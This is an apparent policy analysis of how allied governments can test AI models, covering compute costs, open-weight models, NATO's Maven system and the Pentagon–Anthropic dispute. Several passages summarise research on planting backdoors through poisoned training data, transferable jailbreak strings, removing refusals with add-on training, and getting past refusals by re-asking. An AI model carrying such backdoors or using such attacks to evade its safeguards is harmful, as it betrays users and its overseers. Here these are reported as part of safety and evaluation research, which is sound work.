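To examine a model, a laboratory first has to load the model's weights into its chips' memory. A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in a single byte, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes and can hold the model with 128 gigabytes left over. Such a server cost a few hundred thousand dollars in 2025, and ABCI 3.0 has 766 of them.

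The model also needs working memory, mainly to store data about the conversation so far. The amount depends on the model's design. At 70 kilobytes per word fragment, which is fairly low, a conversation of 100,000 fragments takes 7 gigabytes, so the server could hold at most 18 such conversations at once. If the weights took two bytes each, as they often do during training, the model would need at least two servers.

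Isambard-AI's chips have less memory, about 96 gigabytes each. I calculated this by dividing the total memory reported in *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) by the number of chips. The machine groups its chips in fours, so the one-terabyte model would need three groups, or 12 of its 5,448 chips.

Reading the model's internal activity requires little extra hardware. A model with 60 layers that each pass on 7,000 two-byte numbers produces about 840 kilobytes of activity for every word fragment. Recording all of it for a million fragments would take 840 gigabytes of Isambard-AI's nearly 25 million gigabytes of disk. The classifiers that Casper and colleagues describe for finding a particular fact in this activity are small enough to train on a single chip.

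Training a model takes far more computation than testing it. By the rule of thumb used in the Polish example, a test that generates a billion word fragments with this model takes about 2 × 10^21 operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per fragment, because it also has to calculate how to adjust every weight, and it processes tens of trillions of fragments. Training on 17 trillion fragments would take about 10^26 operations, or 50,000 times as many as the test.

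The table shows what this means for Isambard-AI, assuming that the model uses all of its trillion weights for every fragment and that the chips reach 10% of their theoretical speed in tests and 40% in training.

| Job | Size | Chip-hours | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests by query | 1 billion fragments | 5,600 | 0.01% |
| Large agent test | 1,000 agents using 100 million fragments each | 560,000 | 1.2% |
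| Heavy retraining | 10^24 operations | 700,000 | 1.5% |
| Training from scratch | 10^26 operations | 70 million | 147% |

The billion fragments in the top row are a realistic amount. UK AISI has given models ten attempts at a cyber range, each limited to 100 million fragments, for a total of up to a billion. That campaign would fit within the smallest grant of time on Isambard-AI, which gives first-time users up to 10,000 chip-hours. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each fragment, so they would need even less computation but the same memory.

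These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more, but the gap between testing and training is much larger than that. A country with a few dozen modern chips could inspect almost any model whose weights it had.

### Safety research that needs a large machine

Some safety research needs a machine as large as Isambard-AI. Retraining every weight of a model takes much more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store the planned change to each weight and a record of recent changes. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, so retraining a model with a trillion weights takes about 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of at least 167 of Isambard-AI's chips. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, which is often enough to remove a model's refusals.

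A test of how a thousand AI agents behave when they work together for days is expensive because the researcher has to run all of them, and may have to repeat the experiment to rule out chance. Each agent also rereads much of its earlier work as it goes, which adds to the cost.

Researchers also train small models from scratch to find out where a behaviour comes from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training text is full of stories about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of such text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened but persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. UK AISI took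 part in the project, which ran on Isambard-AI.

In another project on the machine, UK AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, on data poisoning. An attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret phrase, by publishing documents online that end up in a model's training data. The team found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Researchers had assumed that larger models would need more because they are trained on more text.

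Both experiments required control of the model's training data from the start, so an outsider could not run them on a finished model, open or closed. Deeper access to Fable or GPT-6 Astra would not have helped. This requirement is probably the best safety argument for a large public computer, which lets a government study how dangerous behaviour arises without waiting for a company to investigate.

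The models in such experiments are still small. McIntosh-Smith told TechInformed in 2025 that Isambard-AI could train "something like GPT from scratch", and that a latest-generation model would take a few weeks. On the assumptions in the table, five weeks on the whole machine would provide about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than the roughly 10^25 that Harithas gives for GPT-4, released in 2023. Reaching 10^26 would occupy the whole machine for about 18 months.

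### How far open models are behind

For everything else, a laboratory needs a model that someone has already trained. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in summer 2026, measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability. It covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, the institute looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

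It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for people with no security training to suitable for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

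The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even at release.

The institute estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave 4 to 8 months, using outside data on general ability. The research group Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months for hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

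The size of the lag is better established than whether it is shrinking. The old and new ranges overlap, the new one is based on two models, and the institute did not publish the earlier tests in detail. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the closed ones than they appear. The closed models in the comparison came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest improvements the institute had seen. It warns that the results don't predict how soon open models will match those two.

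If the lag held, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. Laboratories and criminals could then study it freely. An ally that can test only open models would have to wait until then to find out what such a model can do, while an ally with early access to closed models could use the intervening months to repair its networks.

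### Chinese, Swiss and French models

The strongest open models are Chinese, so an ally that wants to study AI without American permission will often study Chinese models. This is less awkward for testing than for everyday use, because a laboratory can run the model on a machine with no outside connection, and neither the developer nor the Chinese government will learn what the laboratory asks. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for its comparison.

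A developer could still have hidden something in the weights. The poisoning experiment suggests that a backdoor takes very little data to plant, and a tester who doesn't know the secret phrase may never trigger it. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so the experiment is weaker evidence that someone could hide a complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging code for a particular customer. The risk of a backdoor is a good reason for a ministry to be careful about using a downloaded model for important work, but it shouldn't stop a laboratory from studying one.

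Having the weights doesn't remove every practical difficulty either. CAISI reported that the British and American institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, because of how they had to host it.

Switzerland's Apertus is much weaker, but its developers have published far more about it. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion word fragments in more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the weights, the training code, copies of the model from different stages of training, and the means to reconstruct the training data.

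An overseer can investigate questions about Apertus that would normally require a company's internal records. If the model repeats a false claim about vaccines, a researcher can search the training text for it, then check when in training the model picked it up. No closed developer offers this, and most open-weight developers don't either. But Apertus took only about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a laboratory would learn little from it about the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

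The French company Mistral is somewhere in between. Its Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each word fragment. At one byte per weight, it fits in a single eight-chip H200 server with about 450 gigabytes to spare. Anyone may download, alter and sell it. Researchers can test the model thoroughly, but they can't trace a fault to its source as they could with Apertus, because Mistral has not published the training data. Mistral is subject to the EU's AI Act and has its staff in Paris, so European officials can question it more easily than Z.ai.

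Both models depended on American hardware. The Swiss team trained Apertus on Nvidia GH200 chips in an HPE machine, and Mistral trained its model on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s. This dependence gives the US government some influence over whether their successors get built, but none over the copies that laboratories already have.

### Whether the findings apply to closed models

Suppose UK AISI discovers a weakness in GLM-5.2 that it could find only by examining the weights. Whether Mythos 5.2 has the same weakness depends on what the two models share. Nearly all large language models have a similar basic design and learn by predicting text, so broad findings about how such models learn have a fair chance of applying to both. Developers seem to think so too. Anthropic took part in the poisoning study, and the University of Bristol reports that OpenAI has run its own experiments with the training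 documents from the project on stories about AI.

Even broad findings may change with scale, however. The experimental models had a few billion weights, and the largest closed models may have hundreds of times as many. Companies also do much more of the further training that weakened the effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and they keep their methods secret. An effect that persists after this training in a small model might be negligible in a commercial one.

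Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. In 2023 Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of gibberish that made those models answer requests they would normally refuse. The same strings worked on most harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and about half of those to GPT-4, but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. One likely reason is that the open models had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so they resembled OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's. These models are old, and developers have since added defences against such strings, but the experiment shows that the same attack can succeed far more often on one closed model than on another.

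Findings about safeguards carry over least from open models to closed ones. A company that sells access to a closed model can place filters around it, watch for suspicious customers and ban them. A model on a laboratory's own machine has none of these protections. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither result helps anyone judge how well Anthropic's classifier protects Fable.

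Open models may be most useful for checking the tests. A laboratory can train an open model to have a hidden fault, such as writing insecure code for one customer, and then see whether its usual test queries reveal the fault. A clean result from the same queries on Mythos would mean very little if they had missed the planted fault. Catching it would be some evidence that the queries work, though a more capable model might hide such a fault better.

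## Allied armed forces that use American AI

NATO's military headquarters runs its main AI system, Maven Smart System NATO, on its own classified network. NATO bought the software from the American company Palantir in March 2025. Since then, the Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic for trying to limit how American forces use its models, and President Trump has told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly impose such limits. Both decisions could change what American companies are willing to promise allied armed forces, although neither was about NATO.

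### What Maven does

Maven gathers data from satellites, radars and other sensors to give officers a single picture of the battlefield. The software puts information from separate command systems into a common structure, so people and AI models can search it all together. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025), the purchase announcement from NATO's communications agency, lists targeting, planning and faster decision-making among Maven's uses.

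The agency bought Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months and involved no competing bids, according to Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO did not disclose the price. The US Army has a separate $480 million Maven contract from 2024. NATO's system now has more than 10,000 users, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an interview with the two US Army officers who lead NATO's eight-person Maven team.

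### Models and servers

Maven can run any AI model, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The announcement names two suppliers, France's Mistral and America's Meta, but not the models or versions. Both companies have published the weights of some of their models. If NATO uses downloaded copies, it can keep and test them without either company's permission. To use a closed model, NATO would need either a connection to the developer's servers or the developer's agreement to install the model on NATO's network.

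Accounts differ on where Maven runs. Colonel Arnel David, the American director of NATO's Maven team, told AFCEA that it runs on NATO's own servers in NATO's data centre. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), an automated news summary, places the Maven Smart System on Amazon's cloud. David's account is better evidence for NATO's version, and the summary may describe a different installation. If David is right, an American cloud provider could not cut NATO off in a dispute as suddenly as it could cut off a ministry that rents its computing.

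### Who tests it and who sets its rules

NATO tried Maven in several exercises before declaring it fully operational on 22 June 2026. In one, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the system automated the exercise script and the opposing force's responses. This was a useful trial of the software, but it gave little evidence of how often Maven would mistake a school bus for a missile launcher. NATO's communications agency, which had bought the system, confirmed that it met all the requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board then cleared it for the classified network, but such clearance mainly concerns protecting secrets rather than whether the AI's answers are correct.

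The announcement gives no error rates and does not compare officers working with and without the AI. NATO is being more cautious with its next air command system. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*, Palantir and two competitors will each install their software at NATO for evaluation in realistic missions before the alliance chooses one.

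NATO staff write the rules on who may use which data. A country that supplies intelligence can attach conditions, known as caveats, and Maven can enforce them automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the team's head of AI, gave AFCEA the example of an image that a country marks "not for targeting". The software can keep that image out of the targeting process.

NATO's 2021 principles for military AI require lawful use and a way to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly, but they don't specify which targets a program may suggest. The announcements of Maven's purchase and full capability don't list permitted uses either. Most NATO members, though not the United States, have ratified a treaty that requires them to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty applies to software that only advises a commander.

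Vice Admiral Morley said NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do, Janes reported. He wanted clear constraints on how AI helps with decisions, and care over the data that goes in and comes out.

### Whether Palantir or Washington could stop it

Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, Louis Mosley, said in October 2026 that there were "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn Maven off. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that he also said customers can run the software without Palantir's staff. David, the officer in charge of the programme, says NATO controls every update. These claims are plausible for software on a closed network, but they come from the seller and the officer in charge, so an independent inspection of the code would be better evidence.

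Losing a supplier can also cause problems, even if the supplier has no kill switch. If Washington barred Palantir from serving NATO, through sanctions or an export order like the one of 12 June, Maven would probably keep running but stop receiving security fixes, like a sovereign cloud cut off from its American licensor. Palantir told AFCEA that the alliance owns the software, but that doesn't necessarily mean NATO has the source code and the engineers to maintain it alone.

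Mosley was responding to a dispute over Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. In October Ukraine reported that its terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use drones against Russian attacks. American officials, Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. The timing suggests such a motive but doesn't prove it.

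SpaceX operates the satellites that Starshield depends on, so SpaceX or the US government could restrict Starshield remotely. NATO says it runs Maven on its own machines, so a similar restriction on Maven would normally have to arrive in an update, which NATO could test and reject.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors on Pentagon work.

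The Pentagon issued two designations under separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against one of the designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

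On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had enough reason to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

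The September ruling thus left one designation in place. CCIA, a technology industry association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A British or German company that works for the Pentagon has the same problem, since it may have to keep Claude out of that work even if its own government does not object to the model.

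The Pentagon argued that a commander can't rely on a tool if its maker may forbid a use halfway through an operation. European governments have much the same worry about American suppliers.

### The directive of 5 June

President Trump turned this concern into general policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also may not materially alter such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

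The directive also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on that policy area at the Pentagon under President Biden, saw more continuity than change in the directive and thought an update made sense.

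Horowitz's co-author Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the US National Security Agency, describes a government that depends on technology it did not design and "cannot easily walk away from". In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, he argues that the memo settles who controls a system once the military has it, but not who decides which uses are lawful. The candidates are the developer, the president's own lawyers, the courts and Congress, but not allied parliaments.

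The directive also does little for the privacy of allied citizens. It forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but it names only protections under American law and for American citizens. Anthropic's proposed limit covered domestic surveillance, so it would not have protected people in allied countries either.

### An ally with stricter rules

The American directive would not prevent the Netherlands, for example, from requiring a Dutch officer to check every target that an AI system suggests, because the directive governs only contracts with US agencies. The Dutch could write this requirement into their own orders and purchase contracts, but they could not count on a developer's usage policy to reinforce it. A company that sells to both countries has a strong reason to drop limits that could cost it American contracts.

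The Dutch rule would be harder to apply in joint operations, because it would bind Dutch officers, but an American officer might use a Dutch radar track to choose a target under American rules. A caveat on the data could prevent that while the data stayed in NATO's Maven. The caveat would be less reliable if someone copied the tracked vehicle's position into a message or an American system that ignored it. Dutch testers could cheaply check whether the caveat works by entering marked images in an exercise and looking for any trace of them in the resulting target lists.

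The push for speed also conflicts with a strict rule on human checks. Lubecke told AFCEA that machines must communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", but that people must keep enough control to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. The American and Israeli attack on Iran, in which US forces used Maven extensively, hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026). That is an average of one every 69 seconds. Many teams were presumably working at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey nevertheless called the speed worrying. A country that insists on careful checks would need many more trained officers to match it.

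An ally could also copy the directive's main demand and require that neither the supplier nor the supplier's government be able to disable or alter a system without the ally's consent. Palantir already claims to offer something close to this for Maven. The contract could also give the ally a copy of the source code and the right to test every update. No contract could make an American company disobey an order from the US government, but these terms would give the ally more time to find a replacement.

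### Britain, Australia and the Genesis computers

AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, includes joint work on quantum technology, autonomous vehicles and military AI. Some of this work needs large computers, and the US Energy Department owns several of the world's largest. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines those computers with government data and AI models for scientific research.

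In March, Sofi (2026) argued in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* that the United States had excluded its AUKUS partners from AI infrastructure they need. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) sets out detailed arrangements for working with outside organisations, but its only sentence on international collaboration asks officials to look for opportunities "to the extent appropriate". According to Sofi, the Department of Energy's first 24 partners were all American. Sofi wants Congress to require the department to offer AUKUS governments the same kind of research agreement.

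The order itself is less restrictive than "locked out" suggests. It provides for agreements with "external partners" and doesn't require them to be American, though they must pass vetting and comply with export controls. The department could therefore probably admit a British or Australian laboratory without a new order.

Japan, which is not in AUKUS, became the first international partner on 4 June 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), the two governments plan to spend $1 billion over five years, and their joint teams will have access to the department's computers and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The projects are in civilian fields such as fusion, biotechnology and particle physics. The partnership did not guarantee Japan wider access to American AI, since the Commerce Department cut Japanese users off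 from Fable 5 eight days later.

Britain has moved partway in the same direction. In September its government said it would sign agreements with the United States to combine expertise in AI, computing and fusion, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). Cooperation on fusion would not by itself let British defence researchers use the Genesis computers. Neither Britain nor Australia appears to have announced an agreement that would give its defence researchers that access.

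Access would help these countries build models more than test them. Sofi writes that defence models need computing power measured in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. Britain already has a computer of that scale, Isambard-AI, which can theoretically reach about 5.4 exaflops with 16-bit numbers. But it is a busy university machine, so it is unlikely to be used for secret submarine recordings. Australia is building a top-secret cloud with Amazon, due in 2027, which could hold such data but would still leave the country dependent on an American company.

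If Australia trained a sonar model on a Genesis computer, its recordings and the model's weights would pass through American machines. Sofi proposes legal and technical safeguards to keep the United States from using them without Australia's consent. Australian officials would find it hard to verify that those safeguards worked. But if the agreement let Australia take the weights back to Australia, its testers could examine the model far more thoroughly than they could Fable or GPT-6 Astra.

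### One system, several tests

The main argument for a common system is that allies who fight together need to share information quickly. Lubecke says that after problems in Afghanistan, NATO has spent a decade making slow progress on linking national networks, while his team makes changes within days or weeks. If Finland detects a missile heading for Norway, the warning is useful only if Norway's systems can read it in time. A common system also lets NATO install a security fix once and apply the same data rules everywhere. In JATEC's *Building Operational Advantage*, NATO's transformation command warns against letting new technology divide the alliance into "separate national solutions".

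Some NATO members still want their own systems. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their national forces, and the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" to give a private company's employees access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir's staff take part. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that France has tested its own system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise and that the Dutch parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. A European replacement would reduce dependence on the United States but would need just as much testing.

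Countries can share a system and still test it separately. Their armies face different terrain and equipment, so the same software can be much less reliable in one place than in another. Suppose a hypothetical model correctly flags 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, about 84% of the model's flags will be correct, but if only one in a thousand is, fewer than 5% will be.

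| | Area with many launchers | Area with few launchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles in view | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Launchers among them | 1,000 | 100 |
| Launchers flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 32% |

The model is equally good at recognising vehicles in both areas, yet two out of three warnings are wrong in the second. In practice its recognition would probably vary too, because snow, forest or unfamiliar lorries could confuse it. Greece therefore could not use a good result in a NATO exercise in Norway to judge how far its officers should trust the system on the Aegean islands.

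If all 32 NATO members had to approve every update, Maven would lose much of the speed that justified buying it. NATO could instead install urgent fixes at once and let each country decide when its own forces may use a new targeting function. Some members might then be using a function that others had not yet approved, and commanders would have to plan for that.

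## Arguments for leaving control with the United States, and the replies

NATO members can test Maven independently because the alliance runs it on its own network. Frontier models run in American companies' data centres, so allies need American consent to test them independently, and there are serious security reasons to withhold it. Some of these reasons support limiting who holds model weights, some support letting US agencies test first, and others support keeping most of the world's AI chips under American control. An ally could accept several of these arguments and still insist on testing the models itself.

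### Theft of model weights

Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, which is partly why the Diffusion Rule controlled them. The developer can't cut off someone who has stolen a copy the way it can close a customer's account. Every laboratory that holds a copy gives a foreign intelligence service more staff to bribe and more machines to break into.

The risk of a leak grows quickly as more parties hold the weights. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, independently of the others. If only the developer has a copy, the annual risk is 2%. If 18 partner countries also hold copies, the chance that at least one of the 19 copies leaks that year is 1 − 0.98^19, or about 32%.

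Past leaks give the argument some support. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. But both companies had shared the files fairly freely, so the leaks are weak evidence that a government laboratory with guards and an isolated network would leak a model.

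The developers may be easier targets than the laboratories. Geoffrey Irving's warning about theft by hostile countries applies to them, and Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, has criticised the leading AI companies for lax security, according to *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* (2026). To use invented figures, if the developer's own risk of theft were 30% a year, three allied laboratories at 2% each would raise the total only to 34%. The argument therefore depends on how well the developer protects its own copy, which allied governments can't currently check.

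The best reply is that most allied testing doesn't require a copy of the weights. For example, UK AISI measured the hacking ability of OpenAI's models and made progress against Fable 5's safeguards without holding either company's weights.

Query access also has risks. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets, without needing stolen weights. Giving a vetted laboratory query access adds little to the risk that already comes from selling the model to the public. It adds more if the developer has switched off the safeguards for the laboratory, because someone who stole the laboratory's password could use the unprotected model until the developer noticed.

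Queries also can't rule out hidden failures, and RUSI's research found that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Deeper access doesn't have to mean more copies. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). They work on Anthropic's hardware, in space it provides. This resembles the secure room that Casper and colleagues proposed, and it shows that a developer can accept such an arrangement. Whether Anthropic or Washington would accept it for six foreign officials can only be inferred.

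### American defenders first

Defenders need time to repair the flaws a model finds, so it is safer to tell a few capable defenders first. The White House used this reasoning when it asked for US agencies to test new models before British agencies did. The argument rests on more than national self-interest, because American companies make much of the world's software. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, the repair also protects computers in Oslo and Seoul.

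Allied governments reply that their own infrastructure faces the same attacks. This is true for shared software, but it doesn't settle who should be told about a flaw first. An ally loses most from being told late when the flaw is in equipment that Americans rarely use, or when its officials must decide what to repair before the American company has finished. UK AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 before launch is not known to have caused any such harm, so claims about the harm from late access are still mainly inference.

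In December 2026 a discovery about encryption tested both positions. Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The flaws did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

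The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement mentions no other government. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, adds that the companies had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power.

### Whether allied governments were told

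The public first heard from the US government on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

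The British government knew more about the discovery than the public did. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The NCSC also published its own advice the same day as the American advisory, which would have been difficult without some warning.

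The European Union seems to have known much less. Its officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without enough reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az (2026). Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, asked whether Europeans would ever see the algorithms, and expected the most important information to reach them late.

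| Who | What they are known to have received | Could they check the finding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government | Reports from both companies, and a say in what to disclose | Probably |
| Large American technology companies | Private briefings for at least some of them | Unknown |
| Britain | A classified warning from its American partner | Possibly, since the NCSC called the finding valid |
| Australia | No known private warning, though an agency publicly urged faster upgrades | Unknown |
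| EU institutions | Apparently little beyond the public statements | Apparently not |

Eight American companies joined the NSA's call for upgrades on 2 December, including the two that had found the weaknesses. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, one of the other six, confirming that his company had been "briefed on something". *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Australia among the governments urging faster upgrades, but an agency could do that without a briefing, after reading the American announcement.

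At least one ally, Britain, was therefore told, probably before the public. The evidence that the EU was not told is weaker, since it comes from a summary of one newspaper report. The NSA may also have warned French or German intelligence agencies, which would not have been free to tell the European Commission. But Britain heard through an intelligence relationship that the United States controls, and neither company is known to have told an allied government directly.

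The episode partly supports the case for telling American defenders first. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, and Whitehouse said people who use reputable online services and devices with automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything. American companies supply many of those services, so briefing them early also protected people in Britain.

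But allied governments must also decide how fast to upgrade their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading theirs in the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important British systems, although Whitehouse stressed that it wasn't optional. The difference could be reasonable, because a young software company can change its encryption much faster than a railway can. But a government that knows only that a weakness exists cannot judge whether 2030 is soon enough.

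Secrecy may not protect anyone for long, either. The companies said in their own statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, an attacker might find the details independently while allies still don't know them. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

### Leverage over China

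Janet Egan, a former Australian government official now at the think tank CNAS, makes the most developed case for American control of compute. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues that chips are easier to contain than ideas and methods because they are physical goods from a narrow supply chain. A country that leads in chips can train the strongest models, run them on a large scale and carry out the experiments that lead to further improvements. It can also influence the rules other countries adopt, because they want its technology. Egan therefore wants the most powerful computing to stay in the United States and its closest allies, while other partners get enough for less demanding work and have less reason to buy from China.

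The shortage of advanced chips does constrain Chinese developers. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, as saying that the company's problem was bans on shipments of those chips, not money. But a large lead in chips doesn't produce an equally large lead in models. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. A country with one-seventh of the compute would have to wait nearly three halvings, or about 23 months, to match an American model.

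UK AISI measured a much smaller gap in hacking ability, of four to seven months. The 23-month figure is crude because it assumes both countries devote the same share of their chips to training. Chinese developers may also have used distillation, training their models on American models' answers. Even so, the comparison suggests that control of chips gives Washington less leverage over Chinese models than the raw shares imply.

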